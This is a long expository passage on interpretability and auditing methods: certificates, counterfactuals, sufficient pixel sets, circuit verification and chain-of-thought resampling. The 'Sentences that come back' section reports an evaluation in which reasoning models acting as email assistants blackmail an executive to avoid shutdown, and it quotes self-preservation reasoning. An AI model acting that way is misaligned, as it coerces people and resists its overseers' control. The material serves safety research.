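Measurement error is another possible reason. The figures in the table come from one method of estimating importance, and a second method gave similar contrasts but different circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A claim about which components drive a task can therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

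### Which kind of function the results resemble

The studies that removed components both separately and together can be compared by their ratios:

| Study | What was removed | Joint effect divided by sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Ten components | 0.42 |
| Kendiukhov | Three features | 0.59 |
| Kendiukhov | Two features | 0.74 |
| Yavuz | Subsets of 12 neurons | about 0.8 |
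| Oskin | Logical units in 12 layers | about 1.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three connections | over 100 |

In most of these results, each component seems to have an effect of its own, and further removals add less and less. If the auditor records only whether the answer flips, changing one component at a time will miss those whose individual effects are too small to flip it. Measuring how much each change shifts the output finds most of them.

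The last two rows are closer to an OR, as are the six neurons from the first section that predict a vowel after "an". In these cases, even a graded measure of single removals shows little effect. They prove that trained networks can contain groups that single changes don't reveal, but they don't show how common such groups are. Researchers usually choose components for joint tests because those components already have a measurable or estimated effect, which makes OR-like groups harder to find.

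None of the studies found anything like Rubinstein's function, in which single features do nothing and only particular pairs have an effect, but none was designed to find it. Yavuz tested 66 pairs per case, whereas the models that Li and Subramani studied have at least 229,376 neurons each, and therefore more than 26 billion pairs of neurons.

The samples are all small. Yavuz's results come from 32 cases in models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Kendiukhov's triplet ratios come from eight triplets in one model. Of the two highest ratios in the table, one comes from a single task in GPT-2 and the other from a single model with 125 million parameters and an unusual design.

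## Changing inputs: what counterfactual audits of images, text and reasoning find

Suppose a company screens job applications with a model that rejects anyone whose name, school or postcode signals membership of a certain group. For one rejected applicant, all three do. If an auditor replaces the name with one that signals nothing, the model still rejects the application because of the school and postcode. It accepts the application only if the auditor changes all three fields. An auditor who changed only one field at a time would conclude that none of them affects the decision, even though the group is the only reason for it.

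This is an OR with three fields on, so each field alone guarantees the rejection and is a certificate for it. Changing any one field leaves the decision the same, so the sensitivity at this input is 0. Reversing the rejection requires changing all three fields, which together form the only minimal sensitive block.

Testing many applicants helps less than an auditor might expect. Suppose the auditor collects 1,000 rejected applications from the group. All the names signal the group, and so do 80% of the schools and 80% of the postcodes, independently of each other. Changing the name flips the decision only if neither the school nor the postcode signals the group, which happens in 20% × 20% = 4% of cases. The auditor would find that names matter for about 40 applicants, even though the group matters for all 1,000.

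Starting from an accepted application works better, because adding any one of the signals then leads to a rejection. This works even if there are signals the auditor hasn't thought of, because an accepted application can't contain any of them. If membership of a certain sports club also counts, for example, a rejected application may stay rejected even after the auditor edits all three of the other fields, and the audit would then find no effect.

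If the decision flips after three edits, the auditor still needs a control, because the new school may be better than the old one. The auditor can replace all three fields with different values that signal the original group. If the group explains the decision, the model should still reject that version.

### Bias that a true counterfactual can hide

The owner of a model can also hide a bias that changing a single input would reveal. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe a bank that refuses a loan to a woman with an income of €50,000. The bank truthfully tells her that she would have received the loan with an income of €100,000. It doesn't tell her that a man with an income of €50,000 would have received it too.

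In this example, changing either of two features alone flips the decision. An auditor who changed every feature one at a time would find both, so the concealment works only because the bank chooses which counterfactual to report. In the screening example, the auditor can try every one-feature change and still find none that flips the decision.

Asher and colleagues call a decision overdetermined if there are at least two minimal ways to flip it. By this definition, the loan refusal is overdetermined, but the screening rejection isn't, because the only way to flip it is to edit all three fields. Philosophers use the term differently, as in the example of the two rocks and the bottle. In their sense, the screening rejection is overdetermined and the loan refusal isn't, because the refusal needed both the low income and the applicant's sex.

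They would require an explanation to include a counterfactual for every prejudicial factor that affects the person. The bank would then have to disclose that a man with her income would have received the loan. The requirement would expose the screening model only if a factor can change several features at once. Their definition allows this, so it covers the name, school and postcode together. Someone who treated the name alone as the factor would find that the model's output for this applicant did not depend on it.

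Changing several fields together can also hide effects. In another of their examples, an applicant with an income of €100,000 would get the loan, but not if they also had a conviction for serious fraud. With the same income, they would get the loan if a court had later overturned the conviction and they also had a medal. If one edit flips a decision and another flips it back, an auditor who makes only the combined edit sees no change. Group edits can therefore supplement single edits but not replace them.

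### Images with several sufficient parts

Research on image classifiers gives an idea of how often separate parts of an input are each enough to produce the output. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided images into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. They looked for minimal sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the classifier's confidence in its original label when they blurred or blanked out the rest. The 49 patches have about 560 trillion subsets, so they used a search that extends up to 15 promising sets at a time.

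For about 80% of the images, ten or fewer patches, at most a fifth of the picture, were enough. At least 31% of the images had more than one sufficient set if two sets could share one patch, and 18% did if they could share none. The team had suspected that an image could have more than one sufficient set from examples such as a picture of a school bus, in which a small patch was enough for the label but removing it did not lower the classifier's confidence. The paper reports using 50,000 images, but the team's later summary, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), gives 5,000.

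Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, dropped the fixed grid. Their program ranks pixels by their estimated influence, then moves a circular window over the image until the visible pixels alone produce the original label. It removes the unnecessary pixels from the window and repeats the search from other places. They compared it with the earlier search on the same 3,923 images:

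| Search | Classifier | What a sufficient set must preserve | Images with two or more non-overlapping sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues, original study | VGG | 90% of the confidence | 18% |
| Same search, rerun by Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | 90% of the confidence | 30% |
| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | the top label and 90% of the confidence | 48% |
| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | the top label only | 92% |

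The share rises from 30% to 48% on the same classifier and images because the newer search finds sets that the grid misses. The 92% figure uses a weaker definition, which counts a set even if the classifier gives the label with little confidence. Any search can overlook sets, so each figure is best read as a lower limit for its own definition.

A single sufficient set can be misleadingly reassuring. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and Chockler and colleagues found two sufficient sets that included part of the racket. Another showed only part of the player's shorts, but the classifier still labelled it "racket", with slightly higher confidence (0.25 compared with about 0.23). An auditor who stopped after finding a set that included part of the racket might have concluded that the classifier had learned what a racket looks like.

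If a classifier were monotone and had three non-overlapping sufficient sets, its label would not change as long as one of the sets stayed intact, because every certificate shares at least one input with every sensitive block. Covering one or two of the sets would have no effect, just as editing one or two fields had none in the screening example. Real classifiers aren't monotone, so for them this is only a tendency.

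Seeing several sufficient sets also helps people predict what a classifier will do. In a user study by Shitole and colleagues, participants saw two partly covered versions of an image and chose the one they expected the classifier to label more confidently. According to the team's summary, accuracy rose from 57% to 86% when participants saw a diagram of several sufficient sets and the effect of removing patches from them. Ordinary heatmaps, which show one pattern of importance per image, did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants took about 70% longer with the diagram.

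### Sufficient, necessary and complete pixel sets

Kelly and Chockler extend this approach to three kinds of pixel set. A sufficient set keeps the label when everything else is masked. A necessary set changes the label when only that set is masked. A complete set does both, and no smaller part of it does both.

Averaged over three classifiers and three image collections, about 4% of the pixels were enough for the label, but a complete set that also reproduced the classifier's original confidence needed about 53%. ResNet50 labelled one photograph "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence was only 0.04 when given just the sufficient set. A complete set raised it to 0.76, and masking this set changed the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original 0.6 took 82% of the image, including pixels that lowered the confidence when added. The pixels that "produced the label" can therefore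 be a small fraction of the image or most of it, depending on what they have to reproduce.

A complete set would expose the bias in the screening example. Any one field is sufficient for the rejection, but only all three together are necessary in this sense, so the complete set contains all three. A model that rejects applicants only if all three fields signal the group has the same complete set, although in that model any one field is necessary and only all three together are sufficient. An auditor who reports just the complete set can't distinguish the two models, even though the first rejects many more people. Reporting the sufficient and necessary sets separately avoids this problem.

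Classifiers also differ from one another in the size and location of their sufficient sets. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, computed one approximately minimal sufficient set per image for 15 classifiers on 1,000 images. The average size ranged from 5% of the image for one of the largest models to 25% for an older design. They then compared the locations of the sets for the most accurate model of each of five designs. The average overlap between pairs of models ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared pixels. The overlap score is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of both sets.

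These classifiers may rely on different parts of the image. But if many images contain several sufficient sets, the classifiers could also accept exactly the same sets and rank different ones highest. Showing each classifier the other's set would distinguish these explanations, but Kelly and colleagues compared only each model's highest-ranked set.

### Are masked images a fair test?

A common objection is that these classifiers were not trained on mostly blank images. Kelly and colleagues accept that virtually every masked image in their study lies outside the range of normal images. A classifier that needs 25% of the image may rely on more information than one that needs 5%, or it may just cope less well with masking. The patch-search team adds in its summary that the edge of a black area is itself a visible feature, and that an optimised mask can trick a classifier as tiny malicious changes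 to an image do. The team recommends masking with a heavily blurred copy of the image, after checking that the classifier no longer recognises the copy.

In defence of masking, Chockler and colleagues point out that objects in real scenes often hide one another, and that covering a cat's ear doesn't alter the pixels of its eye. Pixels therefore vary more freely than the words of a sentence or the entries in a medical record. Kelly and colleagues note that the sufficient sets almost always overlap the object as people have outlined it, which would be surprising if the masks produced arbitrary labels.

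Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that an audit doesn't need realistic images. They make small changes to scans that a classifier labels healthy until it labels them diseased. If a change that looks nothing like disease is enough, the auditor has learned something important about the classifier. None of their brain scans or skin photographs had several separate sets of pixels that were each enough to produce the classifier's label, so the percentages for everyday photographs may not apply to medical images.

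The test with the shorts shows that the classifier will label part of a pair of shorts "racket" when given nothing else. The racket was visible in the full photograph, so the test doesn't show that the shorts contributed to the photograph's label.

Evidence from outside the masking test can show whether a feature found by masking also affects ordinary use. The summary of the patch-search work describes a classifier trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A heatmap highlighted a printed character in the corner of some images, and the classifier still diagnosed the disease when the chest was blurred and only the character was sharp. After the researchers removed such characters from the data, classifiers performed significantly better on new images, so the shortcut revealed by masking had affected ordinary use too.

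### Text: low sensitivity on average

For text, researchers have measured sensitivity more directly, but mostly as an average. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), compared transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. Transformers were more likely to compute functions of low sensitivity when their weights were random, and they also learned functions of lower sensitivity when both designs were trained on Boolean functions. Hahn and Rofin gave a theoretical reason in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). They proved that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of the input occupy isolated points among the possible settings of the weights, which makes such functions hard to learn.

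Neither result limits how many features a particular decision needs, because a model can have low average sensitivity and large certificates. If large language models also have low average sensitivity, most single-word edits will leave most outputs unchanged, whatever those outputs depend on. An auditor who finds that one edit has no effect would then have only weak evidence that the word was irrelevant.

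*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) adapted block sensitivity to text and estimated it for 15 language tasks. For each input, the measure is the largest total effect from any choice of non-overlapping groups of words, and the paper averages this value over inputs. The tasks in GLUE, a collection of harder language-understanding tests, had higher values than simple text classification. Tasks with high values were also harder for simple classifiers that work from individual words.

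A certificate is never smaller than the block sensitivity at the same input, so these results suggest that explanations naming one or two words are less likely to be sufficient on the harder tasks. This inference is rough, because the text version of block sensitivity weights each change by how probable the replacement words are, and an average is a poor guide to any one sentence.

### Sentences that come back

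Reasoning models work towards an answer in writing, called a chain of thought, before giving it. Each sentence becomes input for the next, so an auditor can treat the sentences as features and ask which ones led to the answer.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 such texts from one 14-billion-parameter model. The texts were one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of ten difficult mathematics problems, which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They averaged 144 sentences. To test a sentence, the researchers cut the text just before it and had the model continue from there 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning and compared the final answers with those the model gave when the original sentence stayed in place. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions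 of answers, a measure of difference that is zero when the distributions are the same.

Sentences that state a plan or express doubt about an earlier step came out as the most important. But in a simpler test, where the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations shifted the answers most. Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply the answer, but once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually carry out that calculation even if someone deletes the sentence containing it.

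This makes deletion a weak test of any idea that the model tends to repeat. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore keep deleting:

1. Remove the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest in meaning to the removed one.
3. If it is close enough, remove it too and let the model continue from there. Otherwise stop.

A sentence's resilience is the number of times its idea comes back. The idea's effect is measured using only continuations in which it never reappears.

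This amounts to a test of a block, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. We can treat each place where the model could state the idea as a feature that is on if the idea appears there. If stating the idea once is enough for the decision, the decision is an OR of these features, and the auditor has to remove the whole group. This case is harder than the screening example because the model may write the other statements only after the deletion, which makes them resemble backup heads.

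Suppose a decision depends entirely on one idea, and the model restates that idea 90% of the time after each deletion. Deleting the idea once lowers the decision's rate only from 100% to 90%, even though the rate is 0% in continuations where the idea never returns. If the idea were deleted every time it returned, it would come back nine times on average before disappearing.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a test in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns from the emails that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. When they deleted a sentence only once, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When they fully removed its content, planning sentences stood out. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival",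 disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their measured effect was close to zero (0.001 to 0.003).

The result for plans follows partly from how the test works. A sentence such as "The plan is to send an email to Kyle threatening to expose his affair" nearly states the outcome, and in continuations without any such plan, the model was probably already doing something else. The test selects texts in which an idea happens to be absent, which isn't quite the same as forcing it to be absent.

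The self-preservation result is also limited because, as the researchers acknowledge, a written chain of thought may not match what happens inside the model. The prompt still describes the shutdown after every sentence about survival has been removed from the chain of thought, so self-preservation could still influence the model without being written down. The experiment shows that stating the motive made little difference, but it doesn't rule out the motive itself.

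Unnatural edits can mislead here too. The researchers tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences into the model's chain of thought that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other second thoughts. Sentences written by hand or copied from another text mostly had almost no effect. Sentences that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and for some targets eliminated blackmail. In the blackmail test, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, but after only 11.4% of its own. An auditor who tested only handwritten edits might conclude that the chain of thought hardly matters.

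### Hints and names that act through many sentences

Some influences on a model's answer can't be traced to any single sentence in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each they took a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model complete the rest 100 times, repeating this with longer and longer openings.

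The more of the old reasoning the researchers kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence, which suggests that many sentences each contribute a little. An auditor who deleted one sentence would see a small effect at most. Deleting only the hint after the model had written its reasoning would also understate the hint's influence, because the remaining reasoning still carries that influence.

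A candidate's name can influence a model in the same way. In another experiment, the researchers asked a model with 8 billion parameters whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They kept each résumé constant and changed only the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. The chains of thought almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but some considerations appeared more often for one candidate than for another, and these tended to push the decision in the direction of the bias. For Black women compared with White men, the presence or absence of these considerations accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average, though the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

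The method needs decisions that vary from run to run, so the researchers kept only prompts that produced both yes and no answers. On average, 46.3% of the answers were yes. When a decision is this close, a small effect from a name can change it. The sample would have excluded any applicant the model rejects every time, like the one with three signals in the screening example.

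## Testing sufficiency directly: methods, guarantees and costs

In the screening example, the applicant's school alone is enough for a rejection. To prove this, an auditor would have to hold the school fixed and try every combination of the other fields. With 20 other yes/no fields, that takes about a million runs. Any method that tries fewer combinations either relies on a special property of the model or proves something weaker.

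### Deleting features one at a time

An auditor can find a minimal certificate by greedy deletion:

1. Hold every feature at its present value, which certainly guarantees the output.
2. Release one feature. If the features still held guarantee the output, leave it free. Otherwise, hold it again.
3. Repeat step 2 until every feature has had one turn.

Take the lender's rule, x1 AND (x2 OR x3 OR x4), with all four features on, and release them in the order x1, x2, x3, x4. Releasing x1 fails, because the lender refuses anyone without an income. Releasing x2 and then x3 works, because x1 and x4 still guarantee approval. Releasing x4 as well fails, because the applicant could then have no security at all. The procedure returns {x1, x4}, but other orders give other answers:

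| Order of release | Certificate returned |
|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | {x1, x4} |
| x1, x2, x4, x3 | {x1, x3} |
| x4, x3, x2, x1 | {x1, x2} |

The procedure always keeps the security it reaches last, so a lender who would rather not mention the guarantor can release x4 first and still report a true, minimal certificate.

One pass is enough because adding features to a certificate always gives another certificate, whether or not the function is monotone. If the auditor couldn't release x1 while holding the other three features, they can't release it later while holding fewer.

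The result is minimal but can be far from the smallest. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* points out that a function of d features can have a certificate of one feature and a minimal certificate of d − 1 features at the same input. For example, suppose the output is on if x1 is on or if x2 to x100 are all on. When all 100 features are on, fixing x1 is enough to guarantee the output, but an auditor who releases x1 first must keep the other 99.

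Step 2 takes the most computation because it covers every setting of the free features. The four checks in the first row of the table cover 2, 2, 4 and 8 settings. For a monotone function, each check takes only one run, as explained in the section on certificates.

### Trees, linear models and networks

If the auditor can inspect the model itself, the difficulty depends on the kind of model. Barceló and colleagues classified three tasks for models with yes/no features. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size:

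| Model | Find the smallest change that flips the output | Check that a given set suffices | Find the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Neural network | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a linear model, the auditor tests whether a set of held features is sufficient by giving every other feature the value that pushes the score furthest towards a different output, then seeing whether the output changes. To find the smallest sufficient set, they hold features one at a time, starting with those that could push the score furthest, until the remaining features can't change the output. For a decision tree, they check whether every branch consistent with the held values ends in the same output. Each check is fast, but the number of sets to check can be enormous.

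Even checking whether a set is sufficient is hard for a neural network. A proposed counterexample is easy to verify, because one run shows whether the change flips the output. But for networks in general, there is no known proof of similar length that no counterexample exists. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still, because it requires searching over sets and checking each one. No method is fast on every network for any of the three tasks unless P = NP, although particular networks may be easy.

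Searching for changes instead of certificates can also be computationally hard. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2025) reviewed complexity results for counterfactuals and for semi-factuals, which describe changes that leave the output as it was. They found that both are hard to generate in many cases.

Accepting a set that is only close to the smallest doesn't help much either. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) shows this for networks of ReLU neurons, a standard type that outputs zero for negative inputs. Finding a sufficient set within a factor of n^0.99 of the smallest is NP-hard, even in an easier version of the problem where the free features take one fixed set of values. Holding all n features is never worse than a factor of n, so no fast method can guarantee a factor much better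 than n unless P = NP.

### Counting runs of the model

Many auditors can only run the model, so the number of runs is a natural measure of how much work a method takes. For a monotone model with n features, greedy deletion takes at most n runs. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) trace this procedure to Angluin. They prove that any method that picks each new input by changing one feature of an input it has already tried needs a number of runs proportional to n, even if one feature is enough to determine every decision.

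Changing many features at once can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, all switched off, and its output copies one of them. An auditor who switches on one feature at a time needs about 5,000 runs on average to find it. If the auditor instead switches on half of the remaining candidates in each run, the output shows which half contains the feature, and the search takes at most 14 runs.

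Blanc and colleagues found a method that certifies any decision of a monotone model in about k⁸ · log n runs, where k is the certificate complexity C(f). Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, soon reduced this to about k · log n, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Their method is a repeated binary search. If the output is on:

1. List the features that are on. Switch them all off, then switch them on again from the front of the list, and use binary search to find the feature at which the output turns on. Put that feature in the certificate.
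2. Keep it on, drop everything after it from the list, and search again among the features before it.
3. Stop when the features in the certificate keep the output on by themselves.

For the lender's rule with all features on, the output turns on at x2. With x2 kept on, the output turns on at x1, so the certificate is {x1, x2}. With 10,000 features and a ten-feature certificate, this method takes at most 150 runs, while greedy deletion can take up to 10,000.

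Finding the nearest counterfactual can take far more runs. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, give a method for monotone models that takes s(f)^O(Δ) · log n runs, where s(f) is the model's sensitivity, n is the number of features, and Δ is the number of features the nearest counterfactual changes. Trying every group of up to Δ features takes about n^Δ runs, so the method needs far fewer when sensitivity is low. But Δ remains in the exponent, and they prove that this is unavoidable because some monotone models require s(f)^Ω(Δ) runs to find even one nearest counterfactual.

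The method uses a decision tree for the model but builds only part of it. The tree must read every feature whose change alone would flip the output, so only the features on the original input's path need testing. For a counterfactual at distance two, the same argument applies to the path of each input produced by the first change. In a monotone model, the tree's depth is at most a fixed power of s(f), which limits the number of paths.

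The lender with ten requirements accepts any one of ten documents for each. For an applicant with no documents, the method returns all ten billion nearest counterfactuals, whereas certifying the refusal takes at most 80 runs.

A nearest counterfactual shows that no smaller change would flip the output, whereas a certificate guarantees that the output stays the same however much the features outside it change. The fast method is only guaranteed to find a certificate of at most C(f) features, which may not be the smallest one at that input.

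Finding the smallest certificate can take an enormous number of runs. Gupta and Manoj use a function that is on if more than k features are on, or if the only features on are one particular group of k. When k = 10 and all 100 features are on, any 11 features form a certificate, and binary search finds a certificate of at most 11 features in fewer than 90 runs. Only one certificate has ten features, and a 50% chance of finding it requires at least 8.7 trillion runs.

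We can infer that the heavy computation comes from requiring the smallest set, whether a certificate or a counterfactual. If the auditor switches features off instead of on, the same binary search finds a *minimal* flipping group in about s(f) · log n runs.

Without monotonicity, certification takes at least about 2^k runs in the worst case, or roughly a million for k = 20. Blanc and colleagues nearly match this lower bound with a method that takes about 2^k · k · log n runs, but it requires every input to have a certificate of at most k features, and an auditor rarely knows whether this holds. They also prove that an auditor who can't choose inputs and has only random past decisions needs about 2^k of them, even for a monotone model.

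### Certificates that hold for most completions

If a full guarantee costs too much, an auditor can allow a small error. A set S is an ε-error certificate at x if, when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random, the output changes with probability at most ε:

Pr[f(y) ≠ f(x) | y agrees with x on S] ≤ ε.

Testing sufficiency takes few runs, however many features the model has. If 300 random completions all leave the output unchanged, the auditor can be 95% confident that a random completion would change it less than 1% of the time.

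However, the answer depends on how the free features vary. For the lender's rule with only x1 held on, the error is the chance that the applicant has no security:

| How the three securities vary | Error of {x1} |
|---|---|
| Each on with probability 0.9, independently | 0.1% |
| Each on with probability 0.5, independently | 12.5% |
| Each on with probability 0.1, independently | 72.9% |
| All on or all off together, equally often | 50% |

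If the auditor allows an error of 5%, x1 alone counts as sufficient among wealthy applicants but not among poor ones. The set {x1, x2} has an error of zero in every row.

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* gives a method with a guarantee for all functions, monotone or not. The method builds a set of features one at a time, at each step adding the feature that most increases the output's stability under random noise, given the values already fixed. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of uniformly random inputs, it returns an ε-error certificate whose size is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the *average* certificate complexity, which is the mean of C(f,x) over all inputs. This bound doesn't depend on the number of features.

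The guarantee is too loose to give a useful number. One step of the proof bounds the depth of an approximate decision tree by about C²/ε⁹, where C is the average certificate complexity. At ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε⁹ is a billion.

It can also leave out the decision that matters. In the AND of 20 features, one feature that is off is enough to certify an "off" output, so the average certificate complexity is about 1.00002. The only "on" input needs all 20 features. Relaxing the definition slightly doesn't help, because freeing one of them gives an error of 50%. Unless δ is below one in a million, the method may fail on that input and still meet its guarantee.

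Trained networks show the same dependence on how the auditor fills in the rest. Bassan and colleagues took three existing methods that look for sufficient sets of pixels and applied them to a network that reads handwritten digits. They then held those pixels and altered the others in three ways: by small amounts (at most 0.12) chosen to change the prediction, by replacing them with random values, or by turning them all black. The last three columns give the share of images on which the prediction survived:

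| Method | Share of image held | Small targeted changes | Random values | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.4% | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |

The Anchors sets look almost perfectly sufficient under small changes and mostly insufficient against a black background. The high scores under small changes may have little to do with which pixels were chosen. If no change of up to 0.12 per pixel alters a network's prediction, even the empty set is sufficient by this test.

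### Training a network to name its own sufficient set

Bassan and colleagues also tried to avoid the search by training networks to report a sufficient set along with each prediction. The network gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the set. During training, each example passes through the network twice, the second time with the features outside the set replaced. Training penalises wrong predictions, large sets, and second predictions that differ from the first.

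A ResNet-50 image classifier trained this way on ImageNet selected an average of 0.46% of each image's pixels as sufficient for its prediction. This took about a ten-thousandth of a second per image, compared with about two minutes for Anchors. But when the researchers attacked the remaining pixels with small changes, the prediction stayed the same on only 81% of images, so almost one in five of the selected sets were not sufficient. The classifier's accuracy also fell by 4.7%.

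The language model BERT did better on film reviews. When a mask symbol replaced the other words, the sets contained 29% of the words on average and preserved 98% of the predictions. With random words as replacements, the sets grew to 50% of the words and preserved 96%. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in both cases.

These figures come from tests, so they don't prove that any particular set is sufficient. The method also can't explain an existing model, because it trains a new one. And the training rewards any set from which the network can recover its own first answer. In one version of the digit classifier, the network could do this on 99% of images from about five of the 784 pixels, with random values everywhere else, but a person might not be able to recognise the digit from those pixels.

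### Circuits with proofs

For small networks, researchers can prove that a circuit suffices. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier, a program that either proves a limit on a network's output over a whole region of inputs or looks for an exception. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network, and ask the verifier to limit the difference between the two outputs. They offer two guarantees:

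- Input robustness: with everything outside the circuit set to fixed values, such as zero, the circuit stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network on every input in a small region around some examples.
- Patching robustness: on the examples themselves, the circuit stays within the tolerance when the components outside it take any values that the network would produce on some input in a region.

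Patching robustness is closer to a certificate because it covers a range of values outside the circuit. But it covers only combinations that a single input in the region can produce, so it may exclude most mixtures of component values.

Greedy deletion also works on circuits, but it can fail if the test uses one fixed replacement value. In an example by Hadad and colleagues, the output is v1 − v2 + v3, and all three neurons have the value x. Setting any one of them to zero changes the output, so greedy deletion keeps all three. But v3 alone gives the right output, because v1 and v2 cancel. Adding v1 to the circuit {v3} makes the output wrong, which can't happen with a certificate.

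They therefore distinguish four grades of minimality. In their example, six components compute an output that should equal the input x2. The output is on when an odd number of components are on. Component v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 both copy x1, v4 and v5 are on when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, and v6 is always off.

| Grade | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} |
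| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

A researcher who removed one component at a time from {v1, v2, v3} would conclude that all three were essential, although v2 and v3 can be removed together.

Greedy deletion reaches a subset-minimal circuit if enlarging a working circuit never breaks it, which Hadad and colleagues call circuit monotonicity. They prove that this property holds when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that the network can produce together any combination of values it can produce separately. The first condition only requires choosing suitable regions. The second is demanding because the network can never produce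 different values at two neurons that always agree, such as v1 and v2 in the cancelling example.

The experiments used four small image networks. For each set of three images (fewer than that in the tests of minimality), the researchers compared a circuit from ordinary greedy deletion, which checks only the images themselves, with one that the verifier had checked for input robustness at every step:

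| Network | Components | Ordinary circuit: mean size | Ordinary circuits that are input-robust | Proved circuit: mean size | Mean time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

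Ordinary deletion took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, but their size increased when the region grew. For the digit network, allowing each pixel to vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01 increased the average proved circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. In the patching test for everyday objects, the proved circuits contained 65.6 of the 72 filters on average. A strong guarantee can therefore require nearly the whole network, and a circuit that large explains little.

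*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit stays the same when someone edits the set of examples used to find it. The method runs an existing search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps the components that the search selects almost every time. If each subset omits 90% of the examples and the required agreement is 95%, the circuit stays the same under any five additions, deletions or substitutions. This removes components that were selected by chance, and it improved accuracy on unfamiliar images. But it can't correct errors that the search makes consistently. If a search always drops the same half of an OR, we can infer that the method will certify the omission.

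In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit of three connections that chooses a single or double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 small. With the other connections set to zero, the circuit gives the right answer on all 1,280 chosen prompts. To verify it, Somani had to remove the model's normalisation steps and replace attention heads with short programs, so the proof doesn't apply to the original model. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only circuit that made no errors kept all 144 heads.

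*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* and other work with formal proofs remain limited to small models because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. The traffic-sign network has about 270,000 parameters, judging by its layer sizes. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion, about 30,000 times as many, and many deployed language models are larger still. BERT, the language model that learned to name its own sufficient words, has about 110 million parameters, but its word sets passed tests without being proved sufficient. An auditor can sample completions or run a faithfulness test on a deployed language model, but none of these methods can yet prove that a circuit in such a model is sufficient.
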